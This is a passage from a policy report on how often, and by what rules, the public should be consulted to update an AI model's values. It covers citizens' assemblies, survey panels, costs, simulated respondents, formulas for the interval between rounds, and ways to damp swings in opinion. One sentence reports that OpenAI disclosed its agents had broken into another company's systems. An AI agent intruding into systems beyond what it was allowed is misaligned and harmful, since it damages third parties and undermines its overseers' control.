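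That is a good defence of acting on an assembly's recommendation, but it makes staleness harder to measure. A model trained on considered judgements may disagree with everyday public opinion on the day of its release, before any drift. Suppose support for the plain essay is 50 per cent when members arrive, 62 per cent when they leave, and 51 per cent when the same people return two years later. Anyone who compares 62 with 51 will report a collapse, although members have only returned to roughly where they started. Organisers should compare answers given at the same stage of each consultation, either on arrival or at the end.

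### When newcomers reopen a decision

Drawing new members for every assembly avoids these problems but makes decisions less stable. Newcomers have not heard the arguments that persuaded their predecessors or agreed to the compromises they made. They may also reach a different conclusion by chance. Suppose 55 per cent of the public would favour option A after deliberating. If two assemblies of 100 vote independently, they will produce opposite majorities more than one time in five, even though public opinion has not changed. With 60 per cent in favour, the risk falls to about 3 per cent. These figures exclude members' influence on one another, which could make the outcomes vary more.

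Keeping some members would provide continuity, but they would have an advantage over newcomers because they know the subject and the staff. They may also want to defend what they decided last time, and companies and campaigners have more time to lobby long-serving members. If every member leaves at once, however, only the organisers and the developer's staff remember what happened, which gives them considerable influence over inexperienced members. Frazier's Council would have this weakness because it would replace all 100 of its members every two years.

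### East Belgium's two bodies

The German-speaking Community of Belgium, a region of fewer than 80,000 people with its own parliament, divides the work between a permanent Citizens' Council and separate citizens' assemblies. Its parliament voted to create the Council in February 2019. *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy* (Chwalisz, 2019) describes a Council of 24 members who serve for up to 18 months, with a lottery replacing eight of them every six months. The Council chooses topics and convenes the assemblies, also drawn by lot, to write policy recommendations on them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* puts the number of assemblies at one to three a year.

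The Council provides continuity. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article marking the scheme's fifth anniversary, says that the Council's members come from past assemblies and meet annually to set topics for the next twelve months. They can take up suggestions from ordinary citizens, the government, a party group in parliament or at least two Council members. They also monitor what happens to earlier recommendations, helped by regular reports from a permanent secretariat.

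The assemblies bring in new participants, who control more of the process than participants in most consultations do. Each assembly decides the exact wording of its question and chooses the experts it will hear. Its members then present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee and discuss the committee's response. Within a year of that discussion, they can attend another public meeting to hear what the government has done.

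Because eight of the council's 24 members leave every six months, it has less continuity than the word "permanent" suggests. After a year, only eight of the original members remain, so two-thirds of the people choosing topics did not take part in the previous choice. After 18 months, none remain. If an AI scheme copied these terms and held a round every two years, nobody on its council would have served during the previous round. Four-year terms, with half the members leaving every two years, would solve that.

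In East Belgium, a new group of participants has revisited an earlier group's question. Carnegie UK reports that one assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022, and that a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. The later group might have responded to experience, or might just have been stricter. Because it extended the earlier decision instead of undoing it, the case is only a mild test of how well the system handles disagreement between groups.

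The available results are encouraging but come mainly from people close to the scheme. According to the anniversary article, parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in full or in modified form. Seven of the 14 recommendations from the assembly on care had an effect, including scholarships for nursing students. Anna Stuers, who runs the secretariat, says that participants felt politicians took them seriously and that the committees explained their refusals in detail. These results show that parliament responds, but not that having two bodies led to better decisions than a single assembly would have made.

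The article also lists Paris, Brussels, Aachen and Lüneburg as cities that have adopted modified versions of the model. All but Lüneburg are much larger than East Belgium, so their experience should show whether a small region's arrangements can work at a larger scale.

### Using a panel to measure and an assembly to decide

A rotating panel is the best of these designs for measuring change. It can detect smaller changes than fresh samples of the same size, and it brings in new adults, which a fixed panel does not. Its members should answer a short core questionnaire each round and should not deliberate together, so that they stay as similar to the general public as possible.

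Decisions about what a model should value need new participants. The argument for repeating consultations is that the people who live with a model have a right to overrule earlier answers. If the same participants keep their seats, they gradually become the only people who can exercise that right. Drawing new participants for every assembly gives everyone in the population another chance to take part. A small council of former members could then do the work that requires knowledge of earlier assemblies, such as checking whether the developer kept its promises and choosing which clauses to send back to the public. Others should also be able to choose clauses, because the council could protect its old decisions by never reopening them. East Belgium's rule that outsiders can suggest topics helps, and a petition with enough signatures could force a question onto the agenda.

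The panel can also supply the assembly's participants and a control group. For America in One Room, the organisers recruited both from AmeriSpeak, a standing survey panel run by the research organisation NORC. In an AI scheme, panel members who don't attend the assembly could answer its questionnaire at the start and end of the deliberations. If opinion shifted equally in both groups, the cause would more likely be something in the news than the deliberation. Panel members who join an assembly should not return to the panel, because they would be more politically engaged and make its later measurements less representative.

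The panel and the assembly will sometimes disagree. Support for the plain essay might fall to 47 per cent in the panel, while an assembly hears the arguments and votes to keep it. If the developer can choose which result to follow, it will be tempted to pick the one that requires less retraining. The organisers could prevent this by announcing beforehand that the panel's results decide when a question goes back to an assembly, and that the assembly's vote decides the answer.

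## What a round costs and how long to wait between rounds

A survey of a standing panel costs far less than a citizens' assembly, so organisers can afford to run it more often. How often they should consult the public depends on what a round costs, how quickly values change, and how much harm an outdated model does between rounds. Public records cover the cost of a round fairly well, except for retraining.

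### Where the money goes

Recruitment takes more work than the final number of participants suggests. For EuroPolis, a deliberative poll in Brussels before the 2009 European elections, the organisers first interviewed 3,000 people by telephone across the European Union. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, they invited 600 of them at random, and 348 came. They also interviewed 1,300 people for a control group, which brought the total to 4,300 initial interviews. People with little schooling were still under-represented, making up 31 per cent of the population but only 9 per cent of the participants.

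Payments to participants vary. Members of Ireland's 2020–21 assembly on gender equality each received a €500 voucher. For 100 people that is €50,000, or 8 per cent of the assembly's total cost as reported by Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2022). *Frequently asked questions* by Involve, a British charity that organises such events, suggests £20,000 to £30,000 in participant costs for a local assembly of about 50 people. Stipends are among the largest expenses in Boulder, Colorado, according to New America's *Dollars for Democracy*. Cutting payment is a poor way to save money because it drives away people who can't afford to lose a weekend's wages.

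Facilitation is often a bigger expense. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate spent €2.09 million of its €5.9 million on it, according to a government answer to the National Assembly. A thousand people in groups of ten would need a hundred facilitators at once.

Software can do some of a facilitator's work. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial in the London borough of Camden, where 41 residents discussed adult social care in three online sessions. A trained facilitator led part of the conversation, and participants largely managed the rest themselves, with the software prompting anyone who had not spoken. Between 83 and 93 per cent, depending on the session, agreed that they'd had opportunities to share their ideas in the self-managed parts. But there were many silences, and several participants found even 10 to 15 minutes of self-managed discussion too long.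 Quiet people may have had the chance to speak and not taken it, and a consultation on values needs to hear from them too.

Translation is cheap within one country. Ireland spent €69,000 on Irish and sign-language services for its 2016–18 assembly, under 5 per cent of the total. A global consultation would need translation into many more languages, and someone would have to check that a word like "one-sided" sounds equally disapproving in all of them.

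Analysis and administration can cost more than everything else combined. The Scottish Government's *Citizens’ Assembly of Scotland costs and Ministerial Papers* (2023) lists £200,000 for research at Scotland's Climate Assembly, a tenth of the total, and £894,000 for the secretariat, nearly half.

### What whole consultations have cost

The Institute for Government, a British think tank, calculated average costs from an international database, using only the organisers who reported their costs. Participedia, an online catalogue of participatory projects, gives the amount raised for the National Issues Convention, an early American deliberative poll with 459 participants. The Paris figure comes from OIDP's *Assemblée citoyenne de Paris*, the city's entry for an international award. These figures allow only rough comparisons because their currencies, dates and accounting rules differ.

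| Consultation | Total | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Paris's permanent citizens' assembly | €40,000–50,000 a year | Staff are extra |
| Average citizens' jury | £83,932 | A smaller, shorter relative of an assembly |
| Local assembly in Petaluma, California | $450,000 | Five weekends |
| Irish assembly on gender equality | €0.63 million | Salaries are extra |
| Average citizens' assembly | £758,094 | Mixes local and national assemblies |
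| Irish Citizens' Assembly, 2016–18 | €1.51 million | Covered several subjects |
| Scotland's Climate Assembly | £1.97 million | Includes a secretariat |
| National Issues Convention | $3.5 million | Amount raised, in 1990s dollars |
| France's Citizens' Convention for Climate | €5.9 million | 150 members |

Much of the variation comes from what organisers count. For the gender-equality assembly, the Kildare Nationalist's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal* gives a total of over €1.5 million, more than twice the parliamentary figure. Salaries may explain much of the gap, because the Citizens' Assembly's *Procurement and Costs* leaves them out, along with office administration. Scotland's Climate Assembly cost £1.07 million excluding its secretariat, and even the full total omits the time of existing civil servants, which nobody recorded. The apparent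 cost of Paris's permanent assembly, equal to that of one employee, excludes the full-time secretary general, half-time intern and occasional help from other staff that the city also provides.

Meeting online during the pandemic saved organisers a lot of money. Ireland spent €544,000 on venues, catering and accommodation for its 2016–18 assembly and €75,000 for the one on gender equality. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* reports that an earlier Scottish assembly cost £432,000 less than budgeted, after restrictions cut in-person meetings from six to four.

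Headline figures can also cover more than one round. The Camden discussions are part of Waves, a trial whose €1 million budget covers work with two councils. The Camden part alone has four phases, and the first reached over 1,200 residents. Dividing €1 million by 41 participants, or by 1,200, would give a meaningless cost per person.

Organisers of online surveys seldom publish their total costs, but the basic cost is easy to estimate. Paying 1,000 people $12 an hour to answer questions for half an hour would cost $6,000, plus platform fees, translation and staff time. A random sample costs more, because recruiters have to find and persuade people who did not volunteer. The total would probably be tens of thousands of dollars, or perhaps a few hundred thousand.

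Later rounds should cost less than the first because the organisers can reuse software, a website and the translations of any core questions. When choosing an interval, the organisers should count only the extra spending that one more round would cause. This excludes the salaries of a permanent secretariat, if they employ one, because they pay those every year whether or not they hold a round.

### The missing price of retraining

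No developer appears to have published what it costs to retrain a commercial model after a public consultation. The cost would depend heavily on timing. A developer that amends its specification shortly before a planned release would pay mainly for new training examples and tests, because the training run will happen anyway. Between releases, it would also have to pay for a separate run and take engineers away from other work.

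Freedman argues that developers will delay or skip realignment if it costs too much. She expects her own method to be orders of magnitude cheaper than retraining. That is plausible, but she is comparing the work involved rather than actual bills.

The cost of testing is easier to guess. Suppose a round changes ten clauses, the developer writes 100 test conversations for each, and three people each spend five minutes judging every reply. That takes 250 hours, or $10,000 at $40 an hour. Checking whether the update made the model's other behavior worse would add to this, and if a candidate model failed, the developer would have to repeat much of the testing.

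Developers could publish separate costs for consulting, retraining and testing without revealing how they train their models. Until they do, outsiders cannot judge a developer's claim that it cannot afford yearly updates.

### Replacing people with simulated citizens

A developer could make the consultation itself almost free by having a language model answer on behalf of thousands of invented people, as in Mazeika and colleagues' simulated assembly. If the answers matched those of real people, organisers could hold a round every week.

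Under good conditions, simulated answers can closely match real ones. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave the transcripts to a language model. The simulated people reproduced the real ones' answers to the General Social Survey 85 per cent as accurately as the real people did themselves two weeks later. But organisers who interview everyone for two hours could ask them the survey questions directly. The researchers also didn't test how accurate the simulations would be after two years.

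*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from 19 studies comparing Americans with simulated versions of themselves. The simulations were about 75 per cent accurate, but the correlation between simulated and real answers was only about 0.2. This can happen when most people answer alike. If 75 per cent of people choose the same option, a simulator that always picks it will be right 75 per cent of the time but won't distinguish one person from another.

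The simulations were less accurate on political questions than on social ones, and less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or stronger political views. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues had already found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that models' own answers poorly matched those of people over 65 and widowed people. Replacing participants with simulations could misrepresent people with little schooling, a group that real consultations such as EuroPolis already have trouble recruiting.

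The Collective Intelligence Project uses people's answers from Global Dialogues to test how accurately models simulate the views of particular groups in different countries, according to its research director, Zarinah Agnew. National and regional differences could be a serious obstacle. Participants in Arabic-speaking regions categorically rejected the idea that AI might be conscious, while those in southern Europe were open to it. A simulator could match the global average on that question and still be wrong about both groups.

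Even a simulator that was accurate for every group would have trouble detecting drift, because it is trained on text written before a certain date and a new round is meant to find out what has changed since. Suppose support for the plain essay was 58 per cent when the training data ended and is 47 per cent now. A simulator that matched earlier opinion perfectly would still estimate 58 per cent, and the developer would conclude that opinion was stable. The organisers could give the simulator recent news, but it would have to predict how people had reacted to that news, which is what the organisers wanted to learn from the public.

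Switching to a newer simulator can produce the opposite error. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate social and political groups as various Americans would. Its average ratings were close to those of a real survey, although its answers varied less from person to person. But the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period. In a repeated consultation, a change like that would look like drift. Models have improved a great deal since then, but each improvement also changes the simulator. Freezing the simulator avoids this problem but misses drift. If organisers upgrade it, they will need a survey of real people to tell drift from the effects of the upgrade.

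A safer way to save money is to combine the two. The organisers would have the simulator predict the answer of each real participant, measure its average error, and use that to correct its predictions for a much larger set of profiles. If r is the correlation between predicted and real answers, n participants then provide at most as much precision as

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

With r at 0.2, 1,000 participants are worth about 1,042, a saving of 4 per cent. If better simulators raised r to 0.7, the same participants would be worth about 1,960. For now, simulated citizens are more useful for testing draft questions before real people see them.

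### How many old rounds to keep

Organisers can also save money by reusing answers from earlier rounds. Freedman works out how much accuracy this sacrifices when a jury of reward models includes everyone recruited in the last ω rounds. She treats each person's values as an arrow of length 1, which points in a direction set by the weights the person gives to the different components. The distance between two populations is the average distance the arrow tips would have to move to turn one population into the other. Two people with exactly opposite values are 2 apart. The distance between the jury and the current public is then no more than

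$$\text{estimation error}+\text{sampling error}+\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

Estimation error is the average distance between the jurors' true values and the values the developer inferred from their choices. Sampling error arises because a limited number of jurors never represents the public exactly. The last term is staleness, and δ is the most that the public's values can change between consecutive rounds.

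The newest jurors add no staleness. Jurors from the previous round can be out of date by δ, those from the round before that by 2δ, and so on, so the average over all ω rounds is (ω − 1)δ/2. If δ is 0.02, keeping four rounds gives a staleness term of 0.03, and keeping twelve gives 0.11.

Keeping answers from more rounds also adds jurors, which reduces sampling error, but slowly. At the rate Freedman expects for the six components in her experiments, halving the sampling error takes about 32 times as many jurors. Going from four rounds to twelve would cut sampling error by only about a fifth, while more than tripling the staleness term. Unless each round is very small, organisers should therefore drop old answers sooner than the usual advice about large samples suggests.

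The bound applies on the day a round ends. Just before the next round, the public's values may have shifted by another δ, so with an example δ of 0.02, the staleness term for four rounds can reach 0.05. If rounds are twice as far apart, δ can be twice as large. The formula can help organisers decide how many rounds to keep, but not how long to wait between them, because it doesn't include costs. It also gives no guarantee about the jury's decisions, since a small shift in values can reverse a close vote.

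### An illustrative rule for the interval

Each round costs money, but waiting longer lets the model's values drift further from the public's. The rule below, which is original to this report and untested, illustrates that trade-off.

Suppose a round costs C and brings the model back to the public's current view. Opinion then drifts at random in either direction, with a variance of d² a year, so after t years the expected squared gap is d²t. Over an interval of T years the squared gap averages d²T/2. If each squared percentage point of error does harm worth k dollars a year, the total yearly cost is

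$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{k\,d^2\,T}{2}$$

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when

$$T^*=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{k\,d^2}}$$

If d is 3, opinion typically moves about three points in one year and six in four. With k at $100,000, a $500,000 round is due about every 1.05 years and a $5 million round every 3.3. Other values of k give very different answers:

| Harm per squared point a year (k) | $500,000 round | $5 million round |
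|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3.3 years | 10.5 years |
| $100,000 | 1.05 years | 3.3 years |
| $1 million | 4 months | 1.05 years |

Choosing k is a value judgement, because no experiment can establish what it is worth to bring a chatbot's handling of political essays one point closer to what the public wants. Squaring the error is also a choice, because it treats one large gap as worse than many small ones. If k is $100,000, a model that is three points off does $900,000 of harm a year, and one that is ten points off does $10 million. A developer that sets k privately could justify almost any delay, so the organisers should publish k and let participants challenge it.

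The figure for drift is uncertain as well. If d is 1 instead of 3, the recommended intervals are three times as long. Steady movement in one direction calls for a different formula, because the gap grows in proportion to time and the harm grows with its square. If opinion moves v points a year, the best interval is

$$T^*=\sqrt[3]{\frac{3C}{2k\,v^2}}$$

If opinion moves steadily by one point a year, roughly the pace at which support for banning interracial marriage fell, a $500,000 round would be due about every two years with k at $100,000. With the same k and random drift with a d of 1, it would be due every 3.2 years.

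A small error in the interval, such as waiting 18 months instead of 12, does little harm. Under random drift, waiting twice or half as long as the rule recommends raises the total by 25 per cent. Annual assemblies at $5 million each would still be hard to justify with these numbers unless k were much higher.

A bigger round may be a better use of the money than more frequent rounds. If opinion is evenly split, a random sample of 100 people has an average squared error of 25 squared percentage points from chance alone. If k, the yearly harm per squared point of error, is $100,000, that error does $2.5 million of harm a year, however often rounds are held. A sample of 1,000 reduces this to $250,000. An assembly is an expensive way to estimate a percentage, but it is worth holding for the reasons and compromises it produces.

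### Calendar dates or model releases

A developer could consult the public on fixed dates or before each major release. Linking consultations to releases avoids paying for separate retraining and lets participants judge what the new model can do. But the developer could then postpone a consultation by postponing a release, or avoid one by calling a major new model a minor update. Frequent releases would also overwhelm the organisers. NJTPA's *Deliberative Polling*, a guide from a transport planning authority in New Jersey, estimates that a single deliberative poll takes several months from start to finish, so organisers might have to begin work before the model existed.

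Fixed dates make it obvious when a consultation is late. They also let organisers book venues and recruit participants early, and question people at the same time of year in each round. The main drawback is that the results may arrive just after a model release and go unused until the next one.

The delay between asking people and releasing the changed model can matter as much as the interval between rounds. In the illustrative rule, a lag of L years adds kd²L to the yearly cost. With d at 3 and k at $100,000, a half-year lag costs $450,000 a year, close to the $474,000 or so a year that staleness costs between $500,000 rounds held at the recommended interval. A developer that consulted the public every year but took six months to act on the answers would lose much of the benefit.

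A sensible compromise is to consult on fixed dates and set a deadline for using the results. For example, the organisers could publish the results every second March, and the developer could promise that any model released after September would follow them. Earlier releases could proceed as planned. If the developer released nothing new by the end of the year, it would have to update the existing model or explain publicly why it had not.

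### Reviews that came late or not at all

American states have long experience with reviews on fixed dates. In 14 of them, the constitution requires a regular vote on whether to hold a convention to revise it. The vote comes every 20 years in most of these states, every 16 in Michigan and about every ten in the others. Voters nearly always refuse, and none of these votes has led to a convention since the 1980s. In New York in 2017, more than four in five voters said no.

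A vote against a convention does not prove that people like their constitution. Unions, businesses and campaigners often oppose one because they fear losing protections. Still, asking a cheap question before starting an expensive process is a good idea. In an AI scheme, the panel survey could ask whether people want to reopen a clause, as long as the organisers don't treat every "no" as approval of the clause.

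Scheduled votes on whether to hold a constitutional convention depend on politicians. Oklahoma's constitution requires such a vote at least every 20 years, but the state last held one in 1970. Iowa's voters approved a convention in 1920, and the legislature never called it. Both rules were clear, but the people responsible for carrying them out could ignore them with few consequences. A developer's promise to consult the public every two years could fail in the same way. The promise would be stronger if the developer gave the money for the next round in advance to an independent body that could run the round without the developer's permission.

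A review can be late even when people try to carry it out, as happened in British health policy. EQ-5D is a questionnaire that describes a person's health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. To compare treatments, health economists need to know how bad the public considers each combination of problems. In 1993, researchers asked about 3,000 British adults how much length of life they would give up for better health. Someone who considers ten years in a health state equivalent to seven in full health gives that state a value of 0.7. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost, came to rely on these values.

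In 2012 and 2013, researchers interviewed about 1,000 people in England to produce values for a newer version of the questionnaire. NICE advised against using the results in 2017, and independent reviewers found problems with the data and the statistical modelling. The UK then needed another national study, which did not come until the 2020s, so answers from 1993 were still influencing treatment decisions some thirty years later.

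Rejecting poor data was reasonable, but nobody had a replacement ready. Organisers should expect an occasional round to fail and keep enough money to repeat it within months. They should also decide in advance how long the old target can remain in force in the meantime.

The long gap also made the new values hard to interpret. The worst possible state scored −0.594 in the 1993 values and −0.285 in the later English ones, where a negative score means worse than being dead. The newer questionnaire had five levels of severity instead of three, and the interview method had changed too, so it is impossible to tell from the two scores alone how much of the difference came from a change in people's values. This matters because if the public really had come to see very severe illness as less terrible, treatments that relieved it would look less worthwhile. The longer organisers wait, the more likely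 they are to replace the whole method at once. Short surveys with the original questions every few years would preserve a basis for comparison, even if the full consultation ran only once a decade.

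## What to do when opinion swings

A well-run round can still catch the public in an unusual month. Suppose a chatbot's one-sided essays flood an election campaign, and support for letting it write them falls from 58 to 47 per cent in the next round. If the developer retrains toward 47 per cent, it may be responding to a temporary fear with a model that people will use for the next two years. Campaigners would also learn that they can influence training by stirring up alarm just before each round. But if the developer waits for the fear to pass, it may find that opinion has changed for good because people have learned something true about chatbots.

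### Two jumps that looked alike

In October 2021, 52 per cent of Americans wanted stricter laws on gun sales. The following May, attackers killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and 10 at a grocery store in Buffalo, New York. Support rose to 66 per cent in June and fell to 57 per cent by October, according to Gallup's *Diminished Majority Supports Stricter Gun Laws In U.S.* Two years later it was 56 per cent. Gallup has also seen support rise sharply after earlier mass shootings, then fall as news coverage faded.

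Part of the fall may be due to the gun law Congress passed in June 2022, because Gallup asks whether laws should be stricter than they are now. Someone who got the law they wanted could switch to "kept as they are" without supporting gun control any less. A consultation that asked whether chatbots should be "more cautious" about political essays would have the same flaw, because retraining changes the behaviour that "more" is compared with. A question that describes the behaviour itself avoids this problem.

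Finnish opinion on joining NATO also jumped in 2022, and most of that change lasted. The think tank EVA, which has asked Finns about membership every year since 1998, found 26 per cent in favour in autumn 2021. EVA's *Russia's invasion of Ukraine shifted the opinion of a majority of Finns* (2022) put support at 60 per cent after the invasion. Once Finland had applied, EVA instead asked how favourably people viewed membership. The favourable share was 78 per cent in EVA (2023) and 66 per cent in EVA's *Alliance Under Scrutiny* (2025). In April 2026 a different survey, described in the University of Helsinki's *Finns expect decision-makers to clear tensions in the international system*, found 73 per cent support, ten points lower than two years earlier. These figures are not strictly comparable, but all those since the invasion are far above 26 per cent.

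Nobody could have told the two cases apart from the first reading. Both jumps were large. EVA described the Finnish change as broad-based, but the American one was hardly confined to a single camp either, since support fell back among Republicans, Democrats and independents alike. EVA also did its interviews in the second and third weeks of the war, which is just when a cautious organiser would have suspected panic. The obvious difference is that the war continued, while the shootings dropped out of the news. (Finland's government also acted on the new opinion, and some people may have come round to membership because it was settled.)

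There is little comparable evidence about AI. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*, in The Straits Times, reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026 in which 39 per cent of Americans said AI affects society negatively, up from 36 per cent in August. That summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. Chance could explain the three-point rise if the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277. So a frightening incident doesn't always produce a swing, although a poll about AI's effect on society doesn't show how people would have answered questions about a chatbot's behaviour.

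### Four ways to slow a change

A developer can move the target only part of the way toward each new result:

$$\text{new target}=\text{old target}+\alpha\,(\text{new result}-\text{old target})$$

Under partial adjustment, the developer moves the target a fraction α, between 0 and 1, of the way towards each new result. Forecasters call the same rule simple exponential smoothing, and SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* sets it out in this form. With α at 0.5 and a starting target of 50, results of 62, 52 and 52 per cent give targets of 56, 54 and 53. If settled opinion was 52 per cent throughout and the 62 was a temporary swing, the target is wrong by 4 points, then 2, then 1. A developer who set the target to each new result would have been wrong by 10 points in the first round and by none in the next two.

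The target lags behind opinion when a change is permanent. If the target starts at 50 and every result is 62, the targets are 56, 59 and 60.5, so 12.5 per cent of the original gap remains after three rounds. The rule would have set a first-round target of 43 after the Finnish jump from 26 to 60 per cent, which still reflects the former majority's view.

The developer could instead change the target only after two successive rounds differ from it in the same direction, and then only by the smaller of the two differences. On the gun-law figures, this rule would have left the target unchanged after the 66 per cent in June and moved it to 57 per cent in October. Campaigners would also find it harder to shift the target, because they would have to keep people alarmed from one round to the next. But the rule would have made Finland wait until the next annual survey, although 41 per cent of Finns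 wanted a decision within months. With rounds two years apart, a change in opinion that began just after one round would take almost four years to reach the model.

A supermajority rule keeps existing behaviour unless, say, 60 per cent of participants want something else. Such a rule can fail to protect against panics. It would have let the June 2022 gun-law result through and blocked the calmer one in October. It can also make a decision taken in a panic hard to reverse. Suppose the model adds a note of opposing arguments to political essays, and during a panic 62 per cent vote for essays without it. The developer removes the note. In the next round 55 per cent want it back, but the rule requires 60.

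The organisers also have to decide whether to count people without an opinion. In EVA's March 2022 survey, 60 per cent of all respondents supported membership and 19 per cent opposed it. Leaving out those who took neither side raises support to 76 per cent.

The last option is to cap how far the target can move in one round. With a cap of five points, results of 62, 52 and 52 give targets of 55, 52 and 52, a faster recovery than under partial adjustment. The cap doesn't limit changes smaller than five points, even those that are only sampling error. It delays large real changes the most, and a shift the size of Finland's would take seven rounds.

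| Rule | Passing swing (results of 62, 52, 52) | Lasting change (results of 62, 62, 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every round | 62, 52, 52 | 62, 62, 62 |
| Partial adjustment, α = 0.5 | 56, 54, 53 | 56, 59, 60.5 |
| Confirmation in two rounds | 50, 52, 52 | 50, 62, 62 |
| Cap of five points | 55, 52, 52 | 55, 60, 62 |
| 60 per cent supermajority | Switches in the first round and stays switched | Switches in the first round |

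### How much to smooth

If the public's views drift at random, there is a value of α that keeps the target as close to them as possible on average. It depends on λ, the variance of the drift between two rounds divided by the sampling variance of one round. The derivation is short if all errors are in units of sampling variance. With the best α, the target's expected squared error just after an update turns out to be α itself. Drift adds λ to this before the next round, whose own squared error is 1. The new result should get a weight equal to the old target's share of the combined error:

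$$\alpha=\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\alpha+\lambda+1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\alpha=\frac{-\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda^2+4\lambda}}{2}$$

If λ is 0.5, the best α is also 0.5. This method is a simple case of the Kalman filter, a standard way to track a moving quantity through noisy measurements. *State Space Models, Kalman Filtering, and Regime Switching* explains that α should approach 1 when the quantity moves a lot and the measurements are accurate, and 0 when the quantity is stable and the measurements are poor.

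For a consultation on an evenly split question, the formula gives:

| Round | Opinion typically drifts 1 point a year | Opinion typically drifts 3 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people every two years | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 100 people every two years | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 people every two months | 0.23 | 0.53 |

A developer who surveys 1,000 people every two years has little statistical reason to smooth the results across rounds if opinion is drifting by three points a year. The case for smoothing is much stronger when rounds are small or very frequent.

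Those figures allow only for sampling error, not for moods that many people share for a few weeks. If such moods typically shift a result by five points, α for the large two-yearly survey with three points of yearly drift falls from 0.89 to about 0.55. Nobody has measured how big these moods are for questions about chatbots, so an organiser who chose either value would be guessing.

The formula also assumes that many rounds have already gone into the target, so α should be higher early on. If the old target rests on a single round of 100 people and opinion drifts by a point a year, the next round should get a weight of 0.52 rather than the long-run 0.25. If company staff wrote the old target without asking anyone, its distance from public opinion is unknown, and the best α for the first consultation is close to 1. Smoothing is meant to combine evidence about public opinion from several rounds,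 which is no reason to average the public's answers with a company's guess.

Abrupt change is the bigger difficulty. Kanwal and Tran distinguish models in which preferences drift gradually from "regime-switching" models, in which the rules behind people's choices suddenly change. The formula is a model of gradual drift. Organisers who had estimated drift during quiet years might choose an α of 0.2. After a jump like Finland's, their target would then take six rounds to pass 50 per cent.

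Keswani and colleagues come to a similar view from their study of kidney choices. They argue that giving recent answers more weight may suit people who have really changed their minds, while training methods that tolerate noisy data suit people who answer inconsistently. Either method does harm if it is used for the wrong group. They leave open whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or something else, because the answer depends on why the preference changed.

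### Averages that nobody chose

Partial adjustment works only if a point halfway between two answers makes sense, which is true for a percentage but may not be for a rule. If participants in one round wanted a chatbot to write an essay as requested and participants in the next wanted it to refuse, the midpoint could be a chatbot that refuses every second request, or one that writes half-hearted essays for everyone, and neither group asked for that.

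The organisers can average the percentages across rounds rather than blending the options, and the developer follows whichever option the average favours. In the running example, support for the plain essay drops from 58 to 47 per cent. With α at 0.5, the smoothed figure is 52.5, so the plain essay stays. If the next round also gives 47 per cent, the figure falls to 49.75 and the developer switches. With two options, partial adjustment behaves much like the confirmation rule, which is far easier to explain to the public.

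When a population is split into camps, even a well-measured average can match almost nobody's views. OpenAI says future work could define several sets of defaults, each reflecting a different value system. That would help with tone or political balance, where one user's setting has little effect on anyone else, but not with requests that affect third parties, such as instructions for tracking an ex-partner, where one rule has to cover everyone.

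### Whom delay protects

All four rules favour the previous target, and the supermajority rule does so permanently. Suppose two developers serve the same public, 55 per cent of whom want plain essays, but one developer began with plain essays and the other with the note. Under a 60 per cent rule, both keep what they started with, so whoever wrote the first draft, usually a company employee, decides the outcome regardless of the public's answer.

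American opinion on same-sex marriage suggests how long such a delay could last. Support was 27 per cent in 1996 and first reached a majority in 2011, and Gallup recorded 61 per cent in 2016. A 60 per cent rule would therefore have held back the majority's view for four or five years. FOX 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026) puts support at 65 per cent, six points below its peak in 2022 and 2023. Under a two-thirds rule, the change would have passed at the peak but would fail now, despite a comfortable majority in favour both times. The recent fall is also a reason not to treat any lasting change as finished. It has been concentrated among Republicans, whose support for legal recognition fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent now, according to Fortune (2026).

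Defenders of delay can say that it treats good and bad changes alike, and that a public which really wants something will still want it next time. The democratic reply is that the people answering now have to live with the model now. An α of 0.5 gives the current round only half the weight and leaves the other half with earlier respondents, some of whom have since changed their minds or died. Keeping the old behaviour for another two years is also a decision, and nobody voted for it. This reply seems right against open-ended delay, but it is weaker against waiting a few months to see whether an answer holds. Without that wait, a brief change of opinion would bind people for much longer than they held it.

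Organisers could also ask participants how long they are willing to wait. EVA asked a similar question in March 2022, when 41 per cent wanted a decision on NATO in the next few months and another 19 per cent wanted one by the end of the year. It also tested how firm the support was, and 48 per cent said they would back membership even if the country's leaders did not. A developer should ask the public before citing public caution as its reason for delay.

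Several limits would keep damping from blocking change altogether. A simple majority in the first public round should be enough to replace the staff-written target in full. After that, a new majority should need only one confirmation, which could come from a short survey about six months later instead of the next full round. The American gun-law figures had mostly fallen back within four months, though one episode is weak evidence for any particular wait. If the majority holds in the follow-up survey, its position should take full effect, even if a smoothed average would give a different result.

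### Protections that should move more slowly

Some rules arguably should not depend on majority opinion. If 60 per cent of a country wanted chatbots to help people identify and report members of an unpopular religion, a second survey with the same result would not make this help acceptable. The usual argument is that a vote gets its authority from treating everyone affected as an equal, so it cannot be used to take equal standing away from some of them. For this reason, many constitutions do not let an ordinary majority remove certain rights.

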